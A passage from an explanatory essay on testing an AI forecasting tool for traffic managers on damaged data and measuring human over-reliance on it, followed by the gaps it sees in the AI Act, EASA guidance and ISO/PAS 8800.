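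The agency should measure how far the tool's forecasts were off, whether coverage held for each fault, how long the tool took to flag the problem, and whether it also flagged problems on undamaged days. Working traffic managers should then work through the same set of decisions with and without the tool, on both good and damaged data, without knowing which sessions contain faults. The agency should record whether they accepted bad recommendations or rejected good ones, how long they took, and which other sources they checked.

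All four combinations matter. Suppose managers choose a workable plan this often:

| | Good data | Damaged data |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 70% | 65% |
| With the tool | 85% | 55% |

If data are bad 5% of the time, managers succeed in 83.5% of cases with the tool and just under 70% without it. A trial that reported only these averages would favour the tool and hide that it makes managers worse when the data are bad. Switching it off at those times would raise the average only slightly, to 84%, but could prevent a third of the failures on bad data if managers could reach a 70% success rate there without it. It is therefore worth testing what managers do when the tool is switched off.

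The number of planted errors limits what the test can show. If managers catch all 60, their true miss rate could still be 5%, because at that rate they would have about a 1 in 20 chance of catching every one. If one recommendation in ten contains a planted error, the test needs 600 decisions to include 60 errors. Planting errors more often would shorten the test but put the managers on their guard, so the results would overstate their usual alertness.

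The agency should write down the pass marks before it sees any results. Article 9 of the AI Act similarly requires testing against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Next, the tool can run on live data while managers work without seeing its output, which reveals faults that nobody thought to inject. Once the tool is in service, the agency should log the state of the data, the recommendation, the decision and the outcome, so that investigators can tell a bad forecast from a bad decision.

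### Demands that no rule yet makes

The AI Act, EASA's concept paper and ISO/PAS 8800 set no minimum coverage for prediction intervals during an outage and no maximum time for telling the user that a source has failed. They leave these limits to developers and regulators. That is partly sensible, since a two-minute delay matters far more to a tower controller than to someone planning tomorrow's routes. But it also means a developer can report good average accuracy and say very little about outages.

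They also do not prescribe an experiment like the one above, in which trained staff make decisions on deliberately damaged data and the result counts towards approval. Article 14 comes closest, but it requires a design that lets people notice faults and override the output. A developer could meet that requirement with a warning message, an override button and a training course, without measuring how often anyone uses the button when the software is wrong.

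Two smaller requirements are also missing. Every filled-in or estimated value should keep its label all the way to the screen. There should also be a public record of which inputs share an origin, so that a buyer can find out how many of a system's 200 data streams would fail together.
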